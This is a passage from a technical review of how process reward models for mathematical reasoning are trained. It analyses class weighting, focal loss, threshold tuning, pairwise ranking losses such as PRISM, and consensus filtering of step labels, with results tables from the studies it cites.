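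$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{class weight} \propto \frac{1}{E_n}$$

The setting β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0, every class counts as one example, so the weights are equal. As β approaches 1, E_n approaches n and the weights approach inverse frequency.

The idea suits reasoning steps, which often resemble one another, but β has to match the size of the dataset. Heakl, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Dr.LLM*, use β = 0.999 for a different task. This value limits the effective number to 1,000, with these results for two step datasets:

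| Training set | Wrong steps | Correct steps | β | Weight on a wrong step relative to a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 1,132 | 3,216 | 0.999 | 1.4 |
| PRM800K, neutral counted as correct | 96,000 | 704,000 | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| PRM800K, neutral counted as correct | 96,000 | 704,000 | 0.999999 | 5.5 |

At β = 0.999, both classes in PRM800K reach the limit, so the method does no reweighting at all.

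The way the loss is averaged can also cancel the weights. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) trained a step classifier to find errors in biological laboratory protocols and also to judge whole protocols. For the whole-protocol judgement, it used a weighted mean, which divides the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights in the batch. Each processor handled one protocol at a time, so the same weight appeared in the numerator and denominator and cancelled out. Dividing by the number of examples would have preserved the weight.

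Even a loss without class weights can favour one class. The formula in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) averages the loss over the steps of each solution, so a step in a short solution counts for more than one in a long solution. Suppose a dataset has 50 error-free solutions with eight steps each and 50 flawed ones that end at their first error, in step 5. Wrong steps make up 7.7% of the labels but get 10% of the weight in the loss.

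### Why steps are hard to resample

Resampling changes how often training uses an example. Up-sampling repeats examples of the rarer class, down-sampling leaves out examples of the more common one, and balanced batches draw a fixed share from each. On average, using every negative step three times has the same effect on the loss as giving it a weight of 3.

Step labels are hard to resample because one solution contains many steps and the classifier usually scores them all in a single pass. If labelling stops at the first error, a flawed solution has a run of positive labels followed by one negative, so repeating the solution to add negatives also repeats the positives.

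In the dataset of 100 solutions above, using each flawed solution twice raises the share of wrong steps from 7.7% to 11%, and using each ten times raises it to 17%. The share cannot exceed 20%, because each flawed solution has four correct steps for every wrong one.

*BioPRM* has the same limitation. Shao and colleagues aimed to draw 45% correct protocols and 55% faulty ones, using no protocol more than four times per pass. But protocols in their test set average 4.4 steps, and almost all the faulty ones contain a single error. If the training protocols are similar, a sample with 55% faulty protocols would still have only about one wrong step in eight.

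There are two ways to resample individual steps:

- **Mask some labels.** Lambert describes a standard implementation that computes the loss only at the ends of steps and gives every other position a code that excludes it. A developer can apply the same code to randomly chosen correct steps. Their text stays in the input, so later steps keep their context.
- **Make each step a separate example.** *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) converts the Math-Shepherd data into this form, with each step following the steps before it. Developers can then repeat or drop any step, but the model has to read the shared text again each time. For ten steps of equal length, it processes 5.5 times as much text.

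Neither method adds new kinds of error to the training data.

### Tests on step classifiers

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest test of up-sampling. They repeated the training solutions that contained wrong steps, then measured Best-of-8 accuracy using solutions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B for MathVista and WeMath, two sets of problems with images.

| Use of flawed solutions | MathVista | WeMath |
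|---|---|---|
| Once | 74.8% | 46.2% |
| Twice | 75.2% | 46.4% |
| Five times | 75.2% | not reported |
| Ten times | 74.9% | not reported |

The MathVista set has 1,000 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Averaging each result over five runs reduces the randomness from sampling solutions but not from the choice of problems.

The test is still informative because it used the minimum rule, under which up-sampling could raise accuracy only by changing how the classifier ranked steps, not just by shifting the threshold. Up-sampling had little effect. Wang and colleagues don't report how it changed the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

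Zhao and colleagues trained *PULSE*, their detector of factual errors in medical reasoning, with a class weight of 3 on wrong steps, close to the training set's ratio of 2.8 correct steps per wrong one. With this weight, a step with no evidence either way should score 0.49 instead of 0.74. They found the results robust for weights from 2 to 5, but they don't report an unweighted version, so it is unclear whether weighting helped.

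With ideal training, weights of 2 and 5 are equivalent to thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 on the unweighted score. AUROC, one of the study's main measures, would be the same for both weights, but the false rejection rate at a fixed threshold would differ. With a weight of 3, the network rejected about 48% of correct steps on the medical questions, so a user who wanted fewer false rejections would need a lower threshold or a smaller weight.

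Agrawal and colleagues got little benefit from further training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. One possible reason is that many wrong steps already had very high scores. Removing the offset caused by an 88-to-12 mix of correct and wrong steps would lower a score of 0.98 only to 0.87, which still passes. The extra training may also have been too short to undo the offset.

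### How focal loss works

Focal loss comes from object detection, where a model examines huge numbers of image regions and most contain only background. It reduces the loss on examples that the model already classifies well:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_t$$

Here p_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the step's label: r for a positive label and 1 − r for a negative one. The exponent γ sets the strength of the effect, and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, a common choice:

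| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | Share kept | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.25% | 0.0001 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 9% | 0.032 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 25% | 0.173 |
| 0.30 | 1.204 | 49% | 0.590 |
| 0.05 | 2.996 | 90% | 2.704 |

When the classifier gives a step's label a probability of 0.3, the cross-entropy loss is about 23 times the loss at 0.95. With focal loss (γ = 2), the ratio is about 4,600.

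Focal loss does not depend on which class is rarer. It reduces the influence of correct steps only because most of them are easy, and a hard correct step gets the same weight as an equally hard wrong one. Because the loss treats the two labels symmetrically, an ideal classifier still scores a group of steps above 0.5 if most of their labels are positive. With γ = 2, a group with 73% positive labels scores 0.59, and one with 88% scores 0.68. The scores move towards 0.5, but the same steps stay above that threshold and their order doesn't change.

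Focal loss alone therefore doesn't cancel the offset. Developers often combine it with class weights, which do cancel it. Any benefit from focal loss itself has to come from the classifier learning to use better features during training, as with the two cues above.

### Evidence from other tasks

There appears to be no published comparison of focal loss with plain cross-entropy on a step classifier for mathematics. The closest evidence comes from Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, who trained classifiers to pick the best of several generated images. About 63% of their training examples were positive. The table shows the score of the chosen images on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image matches its description:

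| Training loss | Classifier using the image generator's internal signals | Classifier using a separate image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Focal loss | 80.0% | not reported |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 80.5% | 78.6% |

Bucciarelli and colleagues attribute the gain in the first column to a bias towards the positive class. A uniform bias could not cause it, because the system picks the image with the highest score, and shifting every score equally does not change which image that is. If the gain is real, the new losses must have improved the ranking. But weighting made almost no difference to the other classifier, which had a similar imbalance, so the benefit is not reliable.

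Heakl and colleagues provide a weaker comparison in *Dr.LLM*, where they trained small networks to decide whether a language model should skip, run or repeat each of its layers. Only 7.6% of the labels were "skip" and 2.3% were "repeat". Focal loss gave 1.1 percentage points more accuracy than weighted cross-entropy on science questions and 1.8 points more on mathematics problems. But the class weights would have been nearly equal, because β was 0.999 and even the rarest class had thousands of labels, so the baseline was probably close to plain cross-entropy.

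Strong loss weights can cause problems, as in image classification. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, trained a network on 100 classes of small images. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

| Method | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
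| Inverse-frequency weights | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Effective-number weights | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Focal loss | 48.7% | 42.1% | 38.2% |

Inverse-frequency weights reduced accuracy by 11.5 points at an imbalance ratio of 200. The smallest classes at that ratio have only two or three images, and the large weights make training depend heavily on them. This failure is unlikely on step datasets, which have ratios below 10 and thousands of wrong steps. The gentler methods gained 0.5 to 3.2 points.

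### How weighting amplifies label noise

Xie and colleagues describe step-by-step cross-entropy as sensitive to noisy labels. Giving negative steps extra weight makes the problem worse, because some correct steps are mislabeled as negative.

The invented dataset from the discussion of Monte Carlo labels shows how class imbalance and label noise combine. Under the lenient rule, 17 of its 100 correct steps on hard problems get negative labels, and 57 of its 100 wrong steps get positive ones. With the 800 correct steps on easy problems, the dataset has 940 positive labels and 60 negative ones, so inverse-frequency weighting gives each negative label 15.7 times the weight of a positive one.

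Suppose the classifier can distinguish the three groups perfectly. Its ideal scores are then:

| Training loss | Easy correct steps | Hard correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Weight of 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Weight of 15.7 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained with plain cross-entropy accepts every wrong step. Multiplying the loss on steps labelled wrong by 3 happens to classify everything correctly. The weight that balances the labels rejects all 100 hard correct steps, and so would a weight of 9, the true ratio of correct to wrong steps. The best weight therefore depends on the noise as well as the imbalance, so it can't be found by counting labels.

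A classifier trained with focal loss still accepts all the wrong steps, and its scores for them are closer to those of the hard correct steps. Focal loss also gives mislabelled steps more influence, because it can't distinguish them from hard ones. In both cases the classifier gives the label a low probability. When the hard correct steps score 0.83, the 17 of them with wrong labels account for 66% of the group's cross-entropy but 98% of its focal loss.

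Up-sampling has the same problem, since it repeats incorrect negative labels along with correct ones. Wang and colleagues checked Monte Carlo labels on 50 problems from PRM800K and found that labels from a single completer were 78.2% accurate when the completer was weak and 83.4% accurate when it was strong. Their up-sampling test used labels on which two completers agreed, so its results may not apply to noisier data.

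Extra weight on negatives is also wrong for a classifier that is already too strict, such as the one Zhang and colleagues trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels.

### Threshold tuning as a baseline

Threshold tuning needs no retraining. A developer trains with plain cross-entropy, scores a held-out set of labelled steps and picks the threshold that gives the best balance of errors. In the invented dataset, any threshold between 0.57 and 0.83 separates correct steps from wrong ones as well as training with a weight of 3 does.

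Every remedy for imbalance should therefore have to outperform a classifier trained without it whose threshold has been tuned. The fair test is to set both thresholds to give the same false rejection rate and compare the classifiers' false acceptance rates.

The best threshold depends on what the developer wants to optimise. Shao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for wrong steps on validation data. Their classifier then rejected a step only if its correctness score was below about 0.24, which is more lenient than the usual 0.5. On the test set, it accepted 30% of wrong steps and rejected 1.6% of correct ones.

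The held-out steps should resemble those the classifier will judge in use. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tunes the threshold on the GSM8K problems, as is usual for ProcessBench, and also uses them to choose how to turn the model's scores into verdicts. Both choices depend on the benchmark's easiest part, so they may not be the best for Olympiad problems.

The set also needs enough wrong steps. Measuring a false acceptance rate of 20% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 250 wrong steps, or roughly 2,000 steps total if 12% are wrong. Steps from the same solution are not independent, so the number needed is somewhat higher.

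Finally, the held-out labels have to be accurate. In the invented dataset, a threshold of 0.7 classifies every step correctly but matches only 926 of the 1,000 Monte Carlo labels. Accepting every step matches 940, so a developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy on those labels would choose a classifier that catches no errors.

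## Does training on pairs of steps work better?

In pairwise training, the classifier is given a correct and a wrong candidate for the same next step and learns to score the correct one higher. In the main test of this idea, false acceptances fell by about a third but false rejections tripled, and stricter scoring could explain most of the change.

### How the pairwise loss works

Agrawal and colleagues call their method PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling). Each training example consists of a problem, the steps so far, and a correct and a wrong next step. The two classes are therefore balanced by construction. If the correct step scores r⁺ and the wrong one r⁻, the loss for the pair is:

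$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This is the loss of the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. *o1-Coder* (2024) had already described it for pairs of steps.

Let a be the average of the two scores and m their difference, or margin. The two losses are then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log\left(a+\tfrac{m}{2}\right)-\log\left(1-a+\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

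The pairwise loss doesn't contain a, so it ignores the common level of the scores. Cross-entropy depends on both a and m. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a correct step that scores 0.85 and a wrong one, with a small arithmetic slip at the end, that scores 0.80. The first row below shows their example, and the others keep the same margin at lower levels:

| Correct step | Wrong step | Pairwise loss | Cross-entropy |
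|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.77 |
| 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.41 |

In the first row, cross-entropy pushes the wrong step's score down about four times as hard as it pushes the correct step's up. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can also lower the scores of correct steps, because the two steps share most of their reasoning. They consider the pair mostly a success already because the correct step scores higher, but a threshold of 0.5 would still accept the wrong step.

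Shifting all the scores equally leaves the loss unchanged, but shifting all their log-odds equally changes it. For example, scores of 0.98 and 0.95 have a margin of 0.03. Lowering both log-odds by 2 changes the scores to 0.87 and 0.72, which have a margin of 0.15. A classifier that scores nearly everything close to 1 can therefore reduce the pairwise loss by becoming stricter, without ranking any pair better. This holds if the loss uses scores between 0 and 1, as in the worked example.

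### How PRISM builds and orders its pairs

The human labels in PRM800K gave Agrawal and colleagues about 26,000 pairs. To get more, they used later steps of a solution as wrong candidates for an earlier point, a method they call temporal lookahead. In the algebra example, the correct step after x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 is to cross-multiply. The wrong candidate could be the last line of a correct solution, "The numerator is 14", which is true but would come before the work that supports it.

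Lookahead increased the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Agrawal and colleagues preferred lookahead to three alternatives. Steps from other problems are too easy to recognise as wrong, artificially edited steps may contain traces that reveal the editing, and model-written steps need extra filtering or human checks.

Training then moves from easy pairs to hard ones, in four stages defined by the margin that the classifier gives each pair:

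| Stage | Margin | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 23,500 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 23,500 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10,000 |

Agrawal and colleagues discarded pairs in which the wrong step scored higher than the correct one, because they considered these pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. The stages contain 132,000 pairs in total, so this rule and the lower limit of 0.1 presumably removed the other 88,000.

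The discarded pairs include the wrong steps that the classifier overrates most, which are the errors PRISM is meant to correct. Removing these pairs may still help if many are mislabeled. By contrast, the wrong steps in stage 1 score at most 0.5, so in more than half of the training pairs, the classifier already rejects the wrong step at the usual threshold.

### Better ranking or stricter scoring?

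Agrawal and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in several ways and tested each version on PRMBench. The last column gives the original classifier's estimated false acceptance rate if its threshold were made strict enough to match the retrained version's false rejection rate.

| Further training | False acceptances | False rejections | PRMScore | False acceptances, original with stricter threshold |
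|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 | 69% |
| 12,000 pairs, pairwise loss | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 | 60% |
| 12,000 pairs, pairwise loss, easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 | 60% |
| 132,000 pairs, cross-entropy | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 | 63% |
| 132,000 pairs, full PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 | 47% |

Ordering the pairs from easy to hard made little difference with 12,000 pairs. Most of the fall in false acceptances came with the larger set of 132,000 pairs, but only under the pairwise loss. With cross-entropy on the same 132,000 pairs, the false acceptance rate stayed at 67.0%. That run apparently didn't use the easy-to-hard order, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

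The estimates assume that the scores of correct and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples. On that assumption, a stricter threshold would have cut the original classifier's false acceptances to 47%, the same level PRISM reached. The paper gives two slightly different false rejection rates for the original classifier, and using the other one raises the estimates by about 1.5 points. Unequal widths could move them further in either direction.

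The method gave a similar result on ReasonEval-7B. False acceptances fell from 78.8% to 61.7%, while false rejections rose from 4.5% to 13.6%. By the same estimate, using a stricter threshold instead would have lowered false acceptances to 58%, so the retrained classifier may be slightly worse than the original at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Its PRMScore still rose from 60.0 to 62.3, so a higher PRMScore does not necessarily mean a classifier is better at this.

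Agrawal and colleagues provide more direct evidence by plotting curves across thresholds. They report that PRISM has a better trade-off than the original Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which suggests that the ranking did improve somewhat. But they don't report AUROC or compare false acceptances at a matched false rejection rate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

They also offer a proof that pairwise training lowers false acceptances at any given false rejection rate. The proof assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong steps by the same amount. If that were true, PRISM would have fewer false rejections than the cross-entropy classifier at a fixed threshold, but it has about twice as many. The plot they cite in support shows only the scores of wrong steps.

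PRISM's stricter scoring also makes each rejection less reliable. Given PRMBench's mix of correct and wrong steps, the share of rejected steps that are actually wrong falls from about 57% to 44%.

### Results on ProcessBench

Results on ProcessBench show the harm from the extra rejections. The table compares the original classifier with PRISM after the third of its four stages, the last stage for which Agrawal and colleagues give results.

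| Test set | Errors found | Error-free solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% → 73.4% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6% → 58.5% | 85.5% → 72.6% | 66.7 → 64.8 |

On OlympiadBench, PRISM finds 3.9 percentage points more errors but accepts 12.9 points fewer error-free solutions. F1 reached 67.3 after the first stage and fell as the pairs became harder. A developer who cares about this benchmark would therefore stop training after the first stage, although PRMScore kept rising until the third.

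In Agrawal and colleagues' PRMBench results, "TPR" means correct steps accepted. Here it appears to mean errors found, because the figure rises as the classifier becomes stricter. The columns for Omni-MATH look misordered, and some later figures are identical to those for OlympiadBench. With the columns reordered, F1 on Omni-MATH was 66.1 before training and 66.2 after the first stage.

### Is a true step that comes too early wrong?

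Lookahead supplies about nine in ten of PRISM's training pairs, so it matters whether these negatives are really wrong. That depends on what the classifier is for. When it guides a search, an answer that appears before its derivation is a poor next step because nothing supports it yet. For error detection, though, a true statement is not an error, and a good solver may reasonably skip a line of algebra.

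The pairwise loss handles this ambiguity better than cross-entropy does. It requires only that the premature step score lower than the real next step, which is reasonable. Cross-entropy trains the premature step's score towards 0, even if the statement is true. Training with cross-entropy on these pairs therefore introduces label noise, which puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison with PRISM.

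PRMBench's scores for each kind of fault show where PRISM helped:

| Kind of fault | Original | 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 55.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Missing conditions | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Redundant steps | 49.1 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| False statements | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Contradictions | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Errors stated confidently | 78.5 | 75.0 | 75.6 |

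The largest gain is for circular reasoning, in which a solution relies on its conclusion before establishing it. Lookahead negatives resemble this fault, but most of the gain appeared with only 12,000 pairs, apparently without lookahead negatives. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reached 65.8 on circular reasoning by training a classifier on error types instead. Its overall PRMScore of 67.7 was also close to PRISM's.

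PRISM improved much less on false statements and contradictions, and it got worse on errors stated confidently. Its extra rejections therefore seem to depend more on how a solution is organised than on whether its statements are true. That could explain why it did well on PRMBench but did not improve F1 on the harder parts of ProcessBench.

### Effects on search and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of up to 33% for Best-of-N and 22% for guided search. The tests used 100 problems from MATH-500, the AIME 2024 problems, and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. In the Best-of-N tests on MATH-500, the gain was larger for solutions by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than for solutions by a Qwen model from the same family as the classifier.

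These gains don't necessarily come from better ranking, because both methods chose the final answer by a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach each answer. Suppose three solutions reach a wrong answer and score 0.80 each, while two reach the right answer and score 0.85 each. The wrong answer wins by 2.40 to 1.70. If every score were 0.75 lower, the solutions would rank in the same order, but the right answer would win by 0.20 to 0.15.

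The two steps in a PRISM pair always follow the same earlier steps, but guided search also compares steps that follow different ones. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) warns that a classifier trained only on preferences may lose the ability to compare such steps. It found that adding a loss on each step's own score helped.

For reinforcement learning, Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each classifier as the source of reward. The table shows the trained model's accuracy:

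| Test set | Original classifier | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

The gain on GSM8K is large, at 150 more correct answers out of 1,319 if the test sets have their usual sizes. The gain on AMC, another competition set, is only five answers out of 83, and the loss on OlympiadBench is seven out of 675. Reinforcement learning results also vary between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure per test set. PRISM may have provided a more useful reward on easy problems, but there is no sign of a benefit on the hardest ones.

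### Other tests of ranking losses

Other studies of ranking losses mostly report Best-of-N accuracy or F1, so they don't show how false acceptances changed. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) ranks the steps within a single solution instead of comparing candidates for the same step. Its loss trains scores to rise with each correct step and fall with each wrong one, with a large gap between the two groups. In one test, this loss raised Best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 39.8% to 51.4%.

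*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares this loss with cross-entropy on the same Math-Shepherd data. For ordinary classifiers, which read a solution from start to finish, the ranking loss gave higher Best-of-N accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons. On ProcessBench, the study tested one base model, with these F1 scores:

| Loss | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
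| Cross-entropy | 37.8 | 37.7 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| Ranking | 43.0 | 28.6 | 9.5 | 14.0 |

The ranking loss did worse on three of the four sets, possibly because it trains the classifier to score steps relative to one another, which can leave the usual threshold in the wrong place. The classifier may also be better at choosing between solutions than at locating an error.

The Best-of-N gains may not depend on ranking either. In the same study, squared error, which scores each step separately, beat cross-entropy in 16 of the 18 comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) offers a theoretical reason, proving that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the model misorders a pair.

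Training on pairs may work better partly because it balances correct and wrong examples within each problem. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained reward models on labels for whole responses. A pairwise loss gave an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 48.4% for cross-entropy on unpaired, imbalanced data. Balancing the correct and wrong responses to each problem improved the cross-entropy result, but balancing the whole dataset by discarding examples could make it worse.

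The work on biological protocols by Shao and colleagues tests a combination of the two losses without relying on a threshold. After ordinary training, they continued with the classification losses and added a small ranking loss on 10,586 pairs of protocols. The protocols in each pair differed in only one field of one step. The measure below is average precision, which shows how well the classifier ranks wrong steps above correct ones in order of suspicion:

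| Training | Average precision for wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 83.95% |
| Continued without ranking | 82.34% |
| Continued with ranking | 84.17% |

The ranking loss gave 1.83 points more than continued training without it, but only 0.22 points more than stopping after ordinary training. It seems mainly to have prevented the decline that further training otherwise caused. Shao and colleagues ran each version once, so the 0.22-point difference could easily be chance. The ranking version also used more computation.

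## Does keeping only labels that two annotators agree on help?

Keeping only the labels that both annotators agree on, known as consensus filtering, makes the remaining step labels more accurate, and it helped produce one of the strongest 7-billion-parameter classifiers of early 2025. It works well only if the two annotators tend to make different mistakes. It can also remove many of the wrong steps that a classifier needs to learn from. When one annotator is a much larger model, part of the benefit may simply come from that model's knowledge.

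### How Qwen filtered its labels

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, started with about 500,000 problems with known answers. Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote six to eight solutions to each. The team then processed every solution as follows:

1. Split the solution into steps at blank lines.
2. Give each step a hard Monte Carlo label from eight rollouts, using a completer of the same size as the model that wrote the solution, and drop everything after the first negative label.
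3. Have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the solution step by step.
4. Keep the solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step, or if neither finds one.

In the algebra example, the rollouts might place the error at step 6 and the judge at step 5. The filter would then discard the whole solution, even though the two methods agree on steps 1 to 4.

In a test on 860,000 solutions, the Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed for about 40%. On ProcessBench, the classifier trained on only those solutions clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels (mean F1 of 40.1) and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge labels (46.5). Best-of-8 accuracy was nearly the same for all three classifiers.

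Training on only the labels both annotators agreed on matched training on all the judge labels, with 40% of the data. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on a random 40% of the judge labels, so it's unclear whether cleaner labels explain the result. More than tripling the unfiltered Monte Carlo data had almost no effect on F1, so a random cut might have had little effect too.

### Results from the larger run

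Zhang and colleagues also filtered their set of 3 million solutions, which left 1.5 million. The released classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was probably trained on the filtered set, since they describe the same procedure for it and Ding and colleagues list its training set as 1.5 million examples. The table compares the released classifier with the one trained on the unfiltered 3 million and with the judge. Each cell shows the percentage of first errors found, then the percentage of error-free solutions passed.

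| Test set | Trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels | Judge (72B), prompted directly | Released 7B classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.1 / 90.2 | 62.8 / 96.9 | 72.0 / 96.4 |
| MATH | 35.2 / 65.8 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 68.0 / 90.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.2 / 28.0 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 55.7 / 85.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 13.3 / 41.9 | 36.6 / 90.9 | 55.2 / 83.0 |
| Mean F1 | 40.2 | 61.2 | 73.5 |

The released classifier, which is the filtered one, does better than the unfiltered classifier on both measures in every set. The unfiltered classifier rejected so many correct steps on the Olympiad-level sets that a looser threshold might have achieved part of the gain there. It rejected correct steps much less often on GSM8K, and both measures still improved, so the filtered classifier seems better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

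Training on the 1.5 million filtered solutions gave a far higher F1 than training on the roughly 340,000 from the smaller test, while the unfiltered sets gave almost the same F1 at both sizes. This suggests that extra data helps only once the labels are clean. Similarly, a classifier that Ding and colleagues trained on their own Monte Carlo data soon overfitted unless they corrected for noise. But the two Qwen datasets also drew on different mixes of solution writers, and there was no judge-only classifier at the larger size.

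### Hard and soft labels after filtering

Before filtering, classifiers trained on hard and soft labels had the same mean F1. Filtering improved both, but classifiers trained on hard labels then did substantially better than those trained on soft labels on ProcessBench and Best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. They add that a soft label below 1 on a fully correct step weakens the contrast between right and wrong steps, and that eight rollouts give only a rough estimate.

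The invented dataset of 1,000 steps from the discussion of Monte Carlo labels shows how filtering could favour hard labels. About 34 correct steps on hard problems and 38 wrong steps have exactly one successful rollout out of eight, so a step in this group is correct 47% of the time. The soft label of 0.125 is closer to 0.47 than the hard label of 1 is.

If a judge passes 95% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones, keeping only the steps it passes leaves about 32 correct and 15 wrong steps in the group. Now 68% of the group is correct, and the hard label is closer to that fraction than the soft label is, because filtering removed many of the wrong steps that justified a low soft label.

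Zhang and colleagues also used different losses, cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft labels, which may have contributed to the gap.

### Agreement between a weak and a strong completer

In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues label each step with two completers instead of a completer and a judge, and keep only the steps that get the same hard label from both. One completer is weak and the other strong, so they tend to err in opposite directions.

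In a check on 50 PRM800K problems, the weak completer (Mistral-7B-Instruct) labeled 78.2% of steps correctly and the strong one (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) 83.4%. On the steps where the two agreed, 94.1% of the labels were correct.

Simple probability predicts almost the same figure. If two annotators have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make mistakes independently, the accuracy of their agreed labels is:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{a_1a_2}{a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}$$

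Both annotators are right on 65.2% of steps (0.782 × 0.834) and both are wrong on 3.6% (0.218 × 0.166), so the labels they agree on should be 94.7% accurate.

Other pairs did much worse than this formula predicts. In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report:

| Completers | Accuracy of each | Accuracy where they agree | Expected if independent | Steps discarded |
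|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B | 78.2%, 80.1% | 82.3% | 93.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B | 83.4%, 84.7% | 85.6% | 96.5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2%, 83.4% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B | 78.2%, 84.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 28% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-72B | 80.1%, 83.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 30% |
| Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-70B | 80.1%, 84.7% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 28% |

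Two completers of similar strength mostly make the same mistakes. Judging from the figures, the two weak completers were both wrong on about 16% of steps, four times as many as if their errors were independent. They rarely disagreed, so the filter had little to remove. The best pair was two Qwen models, so a difference in strength mattered more than a difference in developer. Wang and colleagues also tried more than two completers and saw no significant improvement.

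The test is small, and when most steps are correct, overall accuracy can be high even if the labels miss many errors. If neutral steps count as correct, labelling every step in PRM800K as correct would be about 88% accurate, which is better than any of the four completers alone.

### How far 5,000 filtered solutions go

For their training data, Wang and colleagues used completers with 3 and 72 billion parameters that can also read images. They kept about 5,000 solutions. The table shows Best-of-8 accuracy for solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with every classifier starting from the same outcome reward model:

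| Training data | MathVista | WeMath |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random solutions | 73.6% | 45.4% |
| 5,000 filtered solutions | 74.8% | 46.2% |
| 5,000 filtered solutions, with up-sampling | 75.2% | 46.4% |
| 300,000 unfiltered solutions, with up-sampling | 75.5% | 46.4% |

Training on 5,000 filtered solutions gave nearly the same best-of-8 accuracy as training on the unfiltered 300,000, and filtered sets of 10,000 or more did better than the unfiltered set. But 5,000 randomly chosen solutions also came within two points of the unfiltered set. Best-of-8 accuracy depends so little on the training data here that a near tie is weak evidence of how well each classifier judges steps. Compared with random selection, filtering gave 12 more correct answers out of 1,000 on MathVista.

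Labelling took 10 hours on eight GPUs for the filtered set and 20 days for the unfiltered one. The filtered set took less time because it needed fewer solutions. For each solution kept, it took about 25% more computing time, because two completers had to work on every step.

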